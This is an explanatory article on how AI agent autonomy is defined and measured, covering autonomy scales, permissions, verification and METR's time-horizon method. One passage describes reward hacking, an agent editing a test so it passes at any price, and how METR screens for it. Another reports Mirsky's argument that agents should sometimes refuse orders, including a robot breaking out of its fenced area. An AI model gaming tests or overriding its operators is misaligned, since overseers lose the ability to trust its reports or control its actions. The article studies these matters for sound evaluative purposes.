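# Can AI systems work autonomously on long tasks, and what should "autonomous" mean?

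## What is being claimed when an AI agent is called autonomous

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take many actions towards a goal. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, takes in text and produces text. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next, while an agent can search files, run commands, read web pages or send messages, and continue based on the results. Most of the experience with agents so far comes from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) attributed nearly half of the agent actions on the company's public interface to software engineering. Anthropic develops the Claude models and sells a coding agent, Claude Code.

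Researchers have no standard definition of "autonomous". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions of agents. OpenAI's agents "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's are systems in which a language model directs its own process and use of tools. An agent that stops every few minutes to ask its user a question fits Anthropic's definition reasonably well but OpenAI's rather poorly. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compared seven definitions from computer science and found that all of them include autonomy, but that there is no standard way to measure it. Calling an agent "autonomous" therefore adds little unless someone explains what the word covers.

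The loose use of "autonomous" has already led to a public dispute. AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, had AIs in 2025 "function more like employees". A critic replied that August that no existing system functioned much like an employee, except on the very simplest tasks. Agents have changed greatly since then. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports the company's own estimates for research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By those estimates, its agents completed 23% of such tasks without human intervention in March 2026 and 46% in October. At that pace, a claim about what agents do alone needs a date, because a false claim may become true within months.

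### How an agent runs

Suppose a developer at an online shop finds that the checkout program applies a discount twice whenever a customer changes the number of items in the basket. She describes the bug to a coding agent and asks for a fix.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a developer's request. The software around the model, which Bolin calls the "harness" and most researchers call the scaffold, puts together a prompt. The prompt contains general instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of what the agent may do without asking, the folder it is working in, and the developer's request. The scaffold sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a tool call (a request to run something).

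The first tool call might search the shop's code for the word "discount". The scaffold runs the search, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. Later calls might open a file, run the shop's automated tests, change a line and run the tests again. The model only produces text, so the scaffold has to carry out every call that reads or changes the shop's files.

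Each pass lengthens the prompt, but a model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. A single run may contain hundreds of tool calls, enough to fill that window. Codex replaces the record of the run with a shorter version once the record passes a certain length. Such choices affect how well an agent does, so a test result reflects both the model and the scaffold. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, picks a scaffold for each model and adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks before measuring the model's performance.

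The loop ends when the model returns a message with no tool call. That message may be a report that the discount now works or a question. In either case, Codex ends the run and returns control to the developer. Nothing in the loop itself establishes that the discount is now correct.

Runs that no user interrupts often end because the agent needs a person's input. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons Claude Code stopped when no user had interrupted it. The most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), followed by gathering test results or diagnostic information (21%), clarifying a vague request (13%), asking for missing passwords or access (12%) and seeking approval (11%).

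Developers are now building agents whose runs have no natural end. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026), which relays a report by Wired, describes a Codex mode, still in testing that August, that would keep the agent working until the user puts it "to sleep" and would let it create follow-up tasks for itself. The start of a run can be just as unclear. Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils ‘Super-agent’ design to handle multiple tasks in parallel* describes an internal agent at the Chinese company DeepSeek that picks up a possible bug from a developers' group chat and tries to reproduce and fix it in the background, even if nobody has asked. Such an agent might start repairing the shop's discount because one colleague complained about it to another.

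### Five questions that "autonomously" leaves open

The developer tells her colleagues that the agent fixed the discount fault autonomously. They still do not know:

- how long the repair would have taken a person;
- how often the agent succeeds at repairs of this sort;
- how often someone stepped in;
- what the agent had permission to do;
- who checked the result.

Organisations that publish figures on autonomy usually answer one or two of these, and different organisations answer different ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a method for measuring "autonomous capabilities" and gives its results in human working time. Anthropic reported that Claude Code was "working autonomously for longer", measured in minutes of elapsed time. OpenAI's 46% is the share of tasks that agents finished without help. All three are sensible measures, but they can move in different directions, so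 treating them as a single trend is a mistake.

### Human time and running time

Human time and running time are the easiest quantities to confuse. Human time is how long a skilled person needs for a task, and it is the usual measure of the task's length. Running time is how long the agent works by the clock.

Suppose the discount fault would take a person eight hours to repair. An agent may repair it in forty minutes, twelve times as fast. Another agent may run for two days on a change that would take a person four hours, because it keeps trying repairs that fail the tests. That is twelve times as long as the person would need. The second task is half the size of the first, but "it worked autonomously for two days" sounds like the greater achievement.

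METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an agent is estimated to complete at a stated success rate, such as 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this is not the length of time for which agents can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a piece of code in one go and have less to look up. METR does not publish exact running times because these vary so much with the setup and with the company that hosts the model.

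The human time for a task also depends on who is timed. METR times skilled professionals who come to the task with little or no background, and compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. An estimate of eight human hours for the discount fault would therefore mean that a newcomer needs eight hours. The colleague who wrote the checkout program might find the cause in a morning, so the agent would save her much less time.

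Anthropic's measurements show how much an agent's running time can differ from the time a human would need for the tasks it can complete. The company timed each stretch of work in Claude Code from when the agent started until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, could complete tasks that take humans nearly five hours with a 50% success rate. Anthropic cited both sets of figures but warned that they are not directly comparable, because METR tests models in an idealised setting with no human interaction, whereas in actual use people interrupt agents and agents stop to ask questions.

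Anthropic took the gap as a sign that users give agents less freedom than the models could handle. That may well be right, but running time is weak evidence for it, and the company calls the measure an imperfect proxy. A faster model finishes the same repair sooner, so its running time falls as it improves; one of Anthropic's models has a mode that produces output 2.5 times as fast. Longer runs may come from harder tasks or more trusting users. The longest runs also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling, but this doesn't show that the models had become less able. If an agent works until someone switches it off, its running time is almost no evidence of its ability.

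### Success, help, permission and checking

One successful repair shows that the agent can fix this fault, but not how often it would. The developer may have made four attempts and told her colleagues only about the fourth, and it would still be true that the agent worked autonomously on that run. Reliability covers both how consistently an agent succeeds across different faults and how consistently it succeeds on repeated attempts at the same fault. METR runs every task six times independently, so a single lucky success counts as one in six.

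An intervention is any correction, hint, approval or rescue by a person after the agent has been given the task. This definition deliberately covers both the developer typing halfway through that the cause is probably in the basket code and her clicking "allow" when the agent requests permission to run a command. A useful count separates the two, because the click takes a second and the hint may have been the hard part of the job. In Anthropic's sample of half a million interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. In 7%, the user had received enough help to continue alone, so the agent hadn't failed, although it hadn't completed the task.

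OpenAI's figures do fairly well by this standard because they state the size of the task in human hours and count only the tasks that agents completed without intervention. For tasks of four to eight hours, TechRadar gives a rate of 35% in October 2026, up from 13% in March. However, these are OpenAI's own estimates for its own agents on its own research work. Results also differed widely by activity, with 79% for monitoring the training of a model and 25% for writing the software that serves models to users, so a single "autonomy rate" is unlikely to describe an agent accurately.

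The amount of help an agent gets depends partly on permission, which is what it may do without asking. Permission is different from capability, which is what the agent can do if allowed. Claude Code makes the user approve each action by default, but the user can turn that off. The same model, repairing the same discount in thirty steps, could therefore need thirty approvals or none, with no difference in ability. Bolin explains that in Codex, the prompt includes instructions on when the model should ask, and the model's commands run in a sandbox (a closed-off area with limits on files and network access). The sandbox covers only Codex's own command tool. Tools the user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits, so the agent may have wider permissions than a user would expect from its settings.

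Claude Duet, an agent for professionals and small businesses that Anthropic opened to a waiting list in October 2026, shows the difference between what an agent can do on its own and what it is allowed to do. It keeps working on its own cloud computer after the user closes the app, and it can pay for things with a virtual card. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App*, Anthropic designed it to ask before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes anything. Some actions, such as trading securities, stay restricted even if the user approves them. Similarly, a shop might let its agent edit a copy of the checkout program but not release the new version to customers without approval. The number of approvals then reflects how cautious the shop is as well as how good the agent is.

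Verification means checking, by a test or a person, that the finished work is correct, and the agent's closing message is no substitute for this. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's researchers found that apparently completed assignments can contain mistakes that take people substantial work to correct. Automated tests help, but only with what they cover. A good test for changes to the basket would probably have caught the shop's double discount before any customer did. When the old tests pass after the repair, the developer learns that the agent has broken nothing they cover, but she still has to find out whether the discount is right. In Claude Duet, only users can mark a task as complete, but they can do so without checking the work.

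Software is easier to check than some other work because a developer can run the program and see whether it works. Anthropic points out that in law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's output may take significant effort. That effort should be counted for the shop too. If the developer needs three hours to check that the forty-minute repair is sound, the agent has saved her five of the eight hours.

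## Definitions of autonomy, from automated machines to AI agents

Engineers were ranking machines by autonomy decades before language models existed. *INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to factory automation in the 1950s and undersea robots in the 1970s. Most scales since then have used a single series of levels, with no human operator involved at the top level. But some scales measure how much a machine can do, while others measure how much people let it do or how wide a range of conditions it can handle. A coding agent that can repair a shop's checkout program but has to ask before every step could rank near the top of one scale and at the bottom of another.

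### Scales built for machines

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people control undersea vehicles from a distance. They treated the operator's control as depending on the degree of automation, how well the sensors and controls work together, and the demands of the task, such as searching for or recovering an object. Later scales often left out part of this. Porter and colleagues found that some account for the difficulty of the task but not the surroundings, while others account only for the surroundings.

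In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed giving one machine several levels of automation at once. In Porter and colleagues' summary, the designer decides how much to automate each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the online shop, the developer might let the coding agent read any file and find the cause of the double discount by itself, have it suggest a few possible repairs, and release the new version herself. The agent then has a great deal of autonomy in the analysis but none in the release. This is a good way to plan a system because the designer can decide about each function separately, and a mistake in one may do far more harm than a mistake in another.

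The best-known scale of autonomy is the Society of Automotive Engineers' (SAE) six levels of driving automation, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise. At Level 0 the driver does everything, and at Level 1 the car has a single automated aid. At Level 2 the car combines several automated functions, but the driver must stay engaged. At Level 3 the car does all the driving under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over. At Level 4 the car needs no driver intervention under specific conditions, and at Level 5 it can drive itself under all conditions.

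Levels 4 and 5 differ only in where and when the car can drive. A driverless taxi that works in one city and stops for heavy snow is at Level 4, even if it never needs help there. Claims about AI agents would be clearer if they came with similar conditions, for example that an agent repairs faults alone in programs that have good automated tests. These conditions are harder to specify for agents than for cars, because all cars have the same task, whereas one agent may fix a program and then book a holiday, and it is hard to see what list of conditions would cover both.

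ALFUS, a framework produced in 2005 for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, rates unmanned vehicles and robots on three separate axes to account for the variety of their tasks. According to Porter and colleagues, these are mission complexity, environmental complexity and independence from a human operator. A robot that crosses an empty car park alone and one that searches a collapsed building alone could score the same for independence but would score very differently on the other axes. METR's measurements of AI agents similarly use the time a task takes humans as a guide to how demanding the agent's unaided work was.

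### Scales built for AI

Lassiter and Bent sort three of the main AI scales by what each one grades. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade the tasks an agent can perform. Morris and colleagues, who proposed levels of artificial general intelligence in 2023, grade the AI's role when it works with a person. Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades the person's role instead. Mirsky's *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) presents a fourth scale, which adapts the driving levels to grade how far an agent makes decisions independently of a human teammate.

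| Level | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: the agent's autonomy | Morris and colleagues: the AI's role | Feng and colleagues: the user's role | Mirsky: the agent's autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restricted | Tool | Operator | Support |
| 2 | Partial | Consultant | Collaborator | Occasional |
| 3 | Intermediate | Collaborator | Consultant | Limited |
| 4 | High | Expert | Approver | Full, under constraints |
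| 5 | Full | Agent | Observer | Full |

Different scales use the same words for different levels. Morris and colleagues use "consultant" at Level 2 for an AI system that contributes only when a person calls on it, whereas Feng and colleagues use it at Level 3 for a person who advises the agent when asked but leaves it most of the work. A company that advertises a "Level 3 agent" therefore tells customers very little unless it also names the scale.

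In Lassiter and Bent's summary of Morris and colleagues, higher levels of autonomy become possible as AI systems become more capable, and each level brings its own risks. For instance, people who rely too heavily on an AI tool may lose their own writing skills, while AI systems acting as experts could displace workers on a large scale. These levels are useful for thinking about which risks to prepare for as AI improves, but less useful for describing a product, since a model capable of acting as an expert can also be used as a tool to correct spelling.

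Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. They adapt their levels of autonomy from the driving levels. An agent with restricted autonomy can do one automated task. With partial autonomy, it can do a range of tasks, but the person it works for must be ready to take control at any time. At the intermediate level, it does most tasks independently but relies on that person for critical decisions. An agent with high autonomy can do everything alone in certain circumstances, and a fully autonomous one needs no oversight.

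Each of these descriptions covers both what the agent can do and how closely someone supervises it. This works well when more capable agents are supervised less closely, but often they aren't. Claude Code with its default settings can do most of the work of a repair, which suggests the intermediate level, but the user approves each action, which suggests a lower one.

Besides autonomy, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score an agent's goals, the breadth of its abilities and its "efficacy", meaning how much it can affect its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter. An agent with limited powers in the physical world gets the same efficacy score as one with complete control of a simulation. For the shop, the efficacy score would distinguish an agent that edits a test copy of the checkout program from an equally independent agent that edits the live one. The scheme is most useful for deciding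 how much oversight an agent needs. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless the agent's capabilities are significantly limited and well aligned with human aims, and its effects are wholly contained.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Mitchell and colleagues, defines levels of autonomy that rise not only as the user gives less input but also as the agent's developers write less of the code. The second condition is useful because a program can run all night without a user and still decide almost nothing if a programmer specified every step in advance.

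Mirsky's scale treats such a program similarly. Level 0, no autonomy, includes a factory robot arm that repeats a fixed sequence of movements even when the part it should be assembling is missing. At Level 2, a robotic vacuum cleaner maps and cleans a room but needs a person when it meets a new obstacle. Level 3 requires an agent to decide when to hand control back. Mirsky's example is a surgical robot that stitches a wound alone and calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding. The robot must both stitch well and recognise when the operation is no longer routine. An agent that asks for help at every step, or never asks, doesn't need this judgement. Mirsky's scale is therefore the best of the four for work in which an agent is usually competent but missing a warning sign would have serious consequences.

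### One request at five levels

Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without user involvement. To show that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capabilities, they describe one agent handling the same request at each of their five levels of autonomy. The agent can browse the web, run code, write documents and operate a computer through its windows and menus. The user, say an analyst, wants help working out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

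At Level 1 the analyst is the operator, and she plans the whole project. The agent suggests queries when she opens a search engine, summarises a report when she clicks a button, and offers to complete her code when she opens an editor to chart data. The agent may be able to plan the research itself, but its developers have left that job to her.

At Level 2, the agent drafts a plan, the analyst edits it, and they divide the work. She gives the agent the reports to read and keeps the data analysis. When a paywall blocks one article, the agent tells her and she decides to skip it. She can also take over the agent's work at any time, for instance if it starts inventing references.

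At Level 3, she becomes a consultant and gives up direct control. The agent plans and does most of the work but asks her which parts of the literature to examine more closely and whether its references are reliable. She can pause it and request changes, but she may not be able to edit its work herself.

At Level 4 the agent shows her the plan without asking for comments. It chooses its own datasets and contacts her only when it needs something like a password or her approval for an action. Before writing the report, it decides on a casual document in bullet points and asks her to confirm that choice. The Level 3 agent might have asked what kind of report she wanted.

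At Level 5, the analyst can only read a log of the agent's actions and press an emergency off switch. If the agent runs into an obstacle, it keeps trying or finds a way around it. Eventually it delivers a full report with charts and code.

The model, the tools and the computer are the same in all five cases, so the agent's capability is the same too. The cases are an illustration, and Feng and colleagues did not build the five versions and compare their reports. The results would probably differ, because the quality of the report depends on the analyst as well as the agent. At Level 2 the analyst could catch an invented reference on the first day, while at Level 5 the agent might build half of its argument on it. Feng and colleagues warn that small errors can compound in this way, but they also think some material may be so complex that a user's help would make the result worse.

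The example also shows why it is risky to judge an agent's ability by watching it work. Someone who saw only the Level 1 version might conclude that the agent couldn't plan, while the Level 5 version would show them that it can produce reports without help, but not whether the reports are any good.

### Is autonomy a design choice or a capability?

If autonomy is purely a design choice, a developer can make almost any weak system fully autonomous by removing the user. Feng and colleagues more or less accept this. They say an agent that can only use a calculator, but runs continuously in the background without supervision, may have high autonomy. In their terms, it lacks "agency", the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which depends partly on its tools. Mirsky's factory arm is an even harder case. It scores zero on Mirsky's scale, but Feng and colleagues' definition, though meant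 for AI agents, would give it a very high score because nobody has to be involved while it runs.

The design definition gives an equally strange result for strong systems. An agent that must ask before every action would have low autonomy, even if it has never needed a correction. That fairly describes how the agent behaves at the company using it, but it could badly mislead anyone who wants to know what would happen if the company removed that requirement.

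If autonomy is a capability, that excellent agent counts as highly autonomous, and the calculator agent doesn't. This is closer to what most people mean when they talk about AI progress. However, the company's staff may be clicking "approve" thirty times per repair, and they wouldn't say the agent works autonomously. The definition also leaves out the agent's permissions, which determine what it can damage today.

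Feng and colleagues give an example in which the difference matters for safety. Some AI companies' safety rules use an agent's ability to complete certain tasks autonomously, such as earning money, as a warning threshold. Suppose one agent earns money alone, and another fails the test because it has to wait for a user's approval. If that approval takes only one click, the two agents are about equally risky, but a test that counts only unaided success would miss the risk from the second.

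Feng and colleagues would like independent bodies to certify an agent's maximum level of autonomy. To measure that level, they propose an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at Level 5. If it doesn't, a user gives approvals and rejections, as at Level 4, and then advice, as at Level 3. The user keeps adding help until the agent succeeds, and the amount of help it needed determines its level.

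This test is sensible, but it seems to measure something different from their definition. The research agent had the same abilities at all five levels, so a test of how much help it needs should give the same result for each version. In practice the results might differ, because a version designed to wait for approval could stall in the first round even though it could have finished the work. Another agent might fail the same round because it isn't good enough, and someone would have to read the logs to tell the two failures apart. The result also depends on the tasks, since the calculator agent would reach Level 5 on a test of arithmetic. Reports of a level from an assisted evaluation should therefore state the tasks and the required success rate.

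Design and capability also depend on each other. A developer can instruct an agent to ask before any consequential action, but the agent has to recognise which actions are consequential, and Feng and colleagues admit that this may be difficult to do reliably. An agent that judges this poorly will act when it should have asked, whatever its official level of autonomy. An agent that may refuse orders needs even more judgement. Mirsky argues that agents should sometimes refuse, as a guide dog refuses to lead its owner into traffic, and imagines a warehouse robot that breaks out of its fenced area to carry explosives away from a fire. A list of permissions would no longer determine what such agents do.

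The best answer to the disagreement is to rate each agent on two scales instead of one. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) rate agents from C1 to C5 for capability and from A1 to A5 for what they call allowed autonomy. All six work at the oil company ExxonMobil, and they point out that organisations already make this distinction for people, who may be able to do a job and still need approval first.

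| Level | Capability (C): what the agent can do | Permission (A): what the organisation lets it do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give a result when called | Carry out one bounded task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Help people make decisions | Give advice that people carry out |
| 3 | Complete tasks that people define | Carry out several steps under supervision |
| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within limits, without approval of each step |
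| 5 | Run an entire operation independently | Make and carry out decisions within policies that people set |

Reviewers first assess the agent's capability, which limits the permission level it can get, so a C3 agent can get at most A3. They then consider the harm the agent could do, whether people could reverse it and who would be accountable. If the risk is too high, they lower the permission level, and if it is still too high at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

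Zheng and colleagues describe two systems in use. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling sensor data. It has C4 capability but runs at A3, because a badly chosen repair could corrupt other data that depends on it. A person monitors the results and approves important actions. The other system answers questions for engineers who review about 20,000 reports a year from oil and gas fields. It has C3 capability and runs at A2, which allows it only to advise. Staff can check the first system's output against reliable records and reverse its repairs, but they have no independent record for checking the second system's answers, and they can't undo the choice of wrongly sized equipment once it is down a well. Verification and reversibility mainly determined how much autonomy each system got, although the two also differ by one step in capability.

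This is a clear improvement on a single scale, and it is the most useful of these definitions for a company deciding what an agent may do. The evidence that it works is still thin. Zheng and colleagues rated their own company's systems, and they leave for future work the question of how judgements about levels vary between applications. The rule that permission can't exceed capability is a policy that other companies may not follow. Somebody can still let a weak agent run unattended, and that agent would be accurately described as something like C2 and A5.

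The capability number also has limits: C4 describes the kind of work an agent can do, but not its success rate or the length of task it can handle. Zheng and colleagues liken a C4 agent to a "senior operator", and a reader who took that job title literally would probably greatly overestimate both. In their own C4 data system, they deliberately keep the reasoning of each part to three or four steps, because language models become less reliable over longer chains.

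### What a single level hides

Porter and colleagues argue that single scales of autonomy group characteristics arbitrarily, which puts very different systems on the same level. The coding agent in the shop may need no approval to edit a test copy but full approval to release the result, so any single level would be wrong for one of those tasks. The car industry has a version of this problem and now uses labels such as "Level 2+" and "Level 2++", partly because of uncertainty over how regulators define Level 3. Levels also don't carry over between industries. According to Porter and colleagues, a human driver is the fallback in a Level 3 car under one current scale, while a Level 3 ship under another has no such person.

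A single autonomy level is also easy to misuse. A developer can present a system as low-risk because its autonomy is only Level 1 or 2, even if it works in surroundings that change quickly and are hard for an operator to control. Marketing can instead exaggerate a system's autonomy. Porter and colleagues cite research showing that the name "Autopilot", for a car at SAE Level 2, led people to think the car was safer than they had reason to believe.

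They propose instead eight scales, each from 0 to 5, with the results drawn as a shape on a chart. Two of the scales concern human involvement. Independence from intervention means that nobody has to step in, and independence from oversight means that nobody has to watch constantly. Many ladders merge these, although an agent that someone must watch all day saves little labour even if the watcher never intervenes. Eight scales with six steps each allow about 1.7 million different profiles. That much detail may suit a safety engineer, but a shop owner choosing between two coding agents needs a shorter description.

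The best argument for keeping ladders is that regulators and buyers need something simple. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels and requires stricter controls at the higher ones. It cites the driving levels as proof that such scales can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice. Porter and colleagues accept that ladders have helped people compare systems and plan their development. Zheng and colleagues add from experience that lawyers and risk managers, not just engineers, have to use the levels, and that people apply a complicated framework inconsistently or ignore it.

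The driving levels have a more mixed record than this suggests. Some US states have written them into law, but in Britain the minister responsible told Parliament during debates on automated vehicles that the levels "lack the precision needed for technical standards". Levels of this kind can help people start discussing a product and still be too vague to determine whether it meets a legal requirement.

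An even shorter scale may be enough when the only question is who can stop an action. Lassiter and Bent describe a four-step scale from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. At the first step, the system makes recommendations and a person decides whether to follow them. At the second, it proposes an action and waits for approval. At the third, it acts unless someone stops it, and at the fourth, it acts with no human involvement. The middle two steps are easy to confuse in a sales pitch because a person is "in control" in both. But if a developer goes to lunch, an agent that needs her approval will leave her program unchanged, while one that only gives her the chance to object may have rewritten it by the time she returns.

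If an agent must have a single overall level of autonomy, the method of choosing it matters. *Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents* (2024) rates research agents in several areas and uses the lowest result, so an agent at Level 3 for running experiments but Level 2 for reasoning and forming hypotheses is Level 2 overall. This protects a laboratory from trusting the agent with a whole project, but it hides the agent's strength from a laboratory that only wants it to run experiments. A separate level for each task would serve both laboratories and still fit on a product label.

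## How long a task agents can complete: METR's time horizon

The shop's owner can't tell from an autonomy level on a product label how large a repair the agent can finish. METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure this. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* as a measure that would work for both very weak and very strong models. Most tests of AI cover a narrow range of difficulty, and the best models reach the top of each new test more quickly than the last. An agent with a 50% horizon of five hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person five hours, however long the agent itself runs.

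METR's graph of these horizons has been very influential. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, called the underlying test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". People who share the graph online often imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of office workers. METR doesn't claim this, and how it measures the horizons shows why the graph alone can't support that conclusion.

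### Choosing the tasks

The original suite had 170 tasks. METR wrote 66 of them to measure models from before 2023, and each is a single step that takes a programmer between one and thirty seconds. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people from a minute to thirty hours. The remaining seven came from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour machine-learning research problems.

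One of the shortest tasks is to pick which of four file names belongs to a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, and fixing a fault in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to achieve a thirtyfold speedup of a program that tests trading strategies. Kwa and colleagues think tasks of around an hour are the shortest that could be worthwhile projects in their own right.

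A task counts as long only if people couldn't easily divide it into independent pieces. METR's example is a thousand one-hour maths problems, which it would treat as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Similarly, fixing forty unrelated one-hour faults in the shop's software isn't a forty-hour task. Replacing the shop's whole payment system might be one, if each repair exposed a new problem that only someone who remembered the earlier ones could understand.

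Nearly all the longer tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a sixteen-hour horizon on such tasks doesn't mean a model can do most things that people do in sixteen hours. He doubted that such a model could watch a new two-hour film and discuss the plot sensibly.

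METR agrees that the number doesn't carry over to other work. In a follow-up study, it found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. "A five-hour horizon" therefore means five hours on software tasks of this kind. An agent that can complete five-hour programming tasks might manage only tasks of a few minutes in another field.

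The tasks are also more clearly defined and self-contained than most work. METR needs a program to score every attempt, so each task has clear instructions and a definite standard of success. The agent has no colleagues to consult, and no customer changes the requirements halfway through. The shop's double discount would make a good METR task if someone wrote down the correct price for every basket, but not if the agent first had to ask the marketing department what the discount was supposed to be.

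Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters by rating the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on sixteen signs of "messiness", such as limited resources, novelty and surroundings that change while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. However, they improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks.

This is reasonable evidence that progress extends beyond the tidiest problems. It doesn't establish how well agents work in an office, because even the messiest tasks in the suite are self-contained and scored automatically. METR later found that agents score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole.

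### Timing people

METR hired skilled professionals to attempt the tasks. They averaged about five years of relevant experience, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally got the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asked them to work as fast as they could. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total.

A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts, which one very slow person affects less than the ordinary average. If one person repaired the discount in two hours and another in eight, the geometric mean would be four hours (the square root of 2 × 8) and the ordinary average would be five.

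This method leaves out failed attempts, and people succeeded in just 286 of their 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. Someone who gives up on a repair after ten hours would have needed more than ten hours to finish it, so leaving out the failures probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer, reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28–47%. METR's choice therefore seems to understate what the models can do, at least compared with the people it hired.

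Those people had never seen the projects before, which biases the comparison in the other direction. Kwa and colleagues measured the effect of familiarity using repairs to METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

The difference is large enough to change what a horizon means for an employer. If the same ratios held at the shop, an agent with a five-hour horizon would have a 50% chance of completing jobs that take the checkout program's author between about seventeen minutes and an hour. METR tested only a small set of repairs, so the ratios may not hold elsewhere, but it is unsurprising that people who know the code work faster. METR accepts this point but designs tasks that need no background, because this is fair to both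 the people and the agents. That is a good reason for the design, but it doesn't help an employer who wants to compare an agent with experienced staff.

Some critics think unfamiliarity explains only part of the problem. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared horizons on METR's scale with figures that OpenAI and Google published in 2026 about agents doing the companies' own work. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam thinks familiarity explains at most a tenfold difference.

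These ratios are rough because Naam estimated the METR-style horizon from models' scores on a different index and adjusted OpenAI's figures himself. But his adjustment favoured the agents, and a gap this large is hard to dismiss as a conversion error.

### Running and scoring the agents

METR then gives the same tasks to an agent, which works on each one until it finishes or reaches a limit on time or on how much text it can process. METR scores every run as a success or a failure. Some tasks naturally have only these two outcomes, and for the others METR sets a passing score that represents human performance. On the eight-hour research problems, the agent has to match the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

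An agent can also pass by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. Suppose the shop's developer asks the agent to fix the code so that the discount test passes, and the agent instead edits the test to pass at any price. An automatic scorer might count that as a success. METR searches for such runs using language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious ones before METR finalizes the scores. Partly for this reason, measuring one model takes at least one to two weeks.

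### From successes and failures to a horizon

An agent usually completes most of the short tasks, some of the medium ones and few of the long ones. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests this is because agents often have the skills and knowledge for each step but struggle to string many steps together.

To turn the pattern into a single number, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% success to nearly 0% as tasks get longer:

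p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

p is the predicted probability that the agent completes a task, and t is the task's length in human time. h is the agent's 50% time horizon, in the same units as t. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and turns 0 into 0.5. Since log₂ increases by 1 whenever its argument doubles, the step from ten minutes to twenty counts the same in the formula as the step from ten hours to twenty.

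METR knows t for every task and whether the agent succeeded in each run. It then finds the values of h and β that best fit these results. METR gives less weight to each task in a group of similar tasks, so that one type of problem can't dominate. For example, nine variations on the same problem count as much as three unrelated tasks.

Suppose the fit gives h = 289 minutes. This is close to METR's original estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which the podcast episode AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives as 4 hours and 50 minutes. Suppose also that β is 0.4, a value chosen only for illustration. For a one-hour task:

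- log₂ 289 − log₂ 60 is about 2.27.
- Multiplying by 0.4 gives 0.91.
- σ(0.91) is about 0.71, so the agent should succeed 71% of the time.

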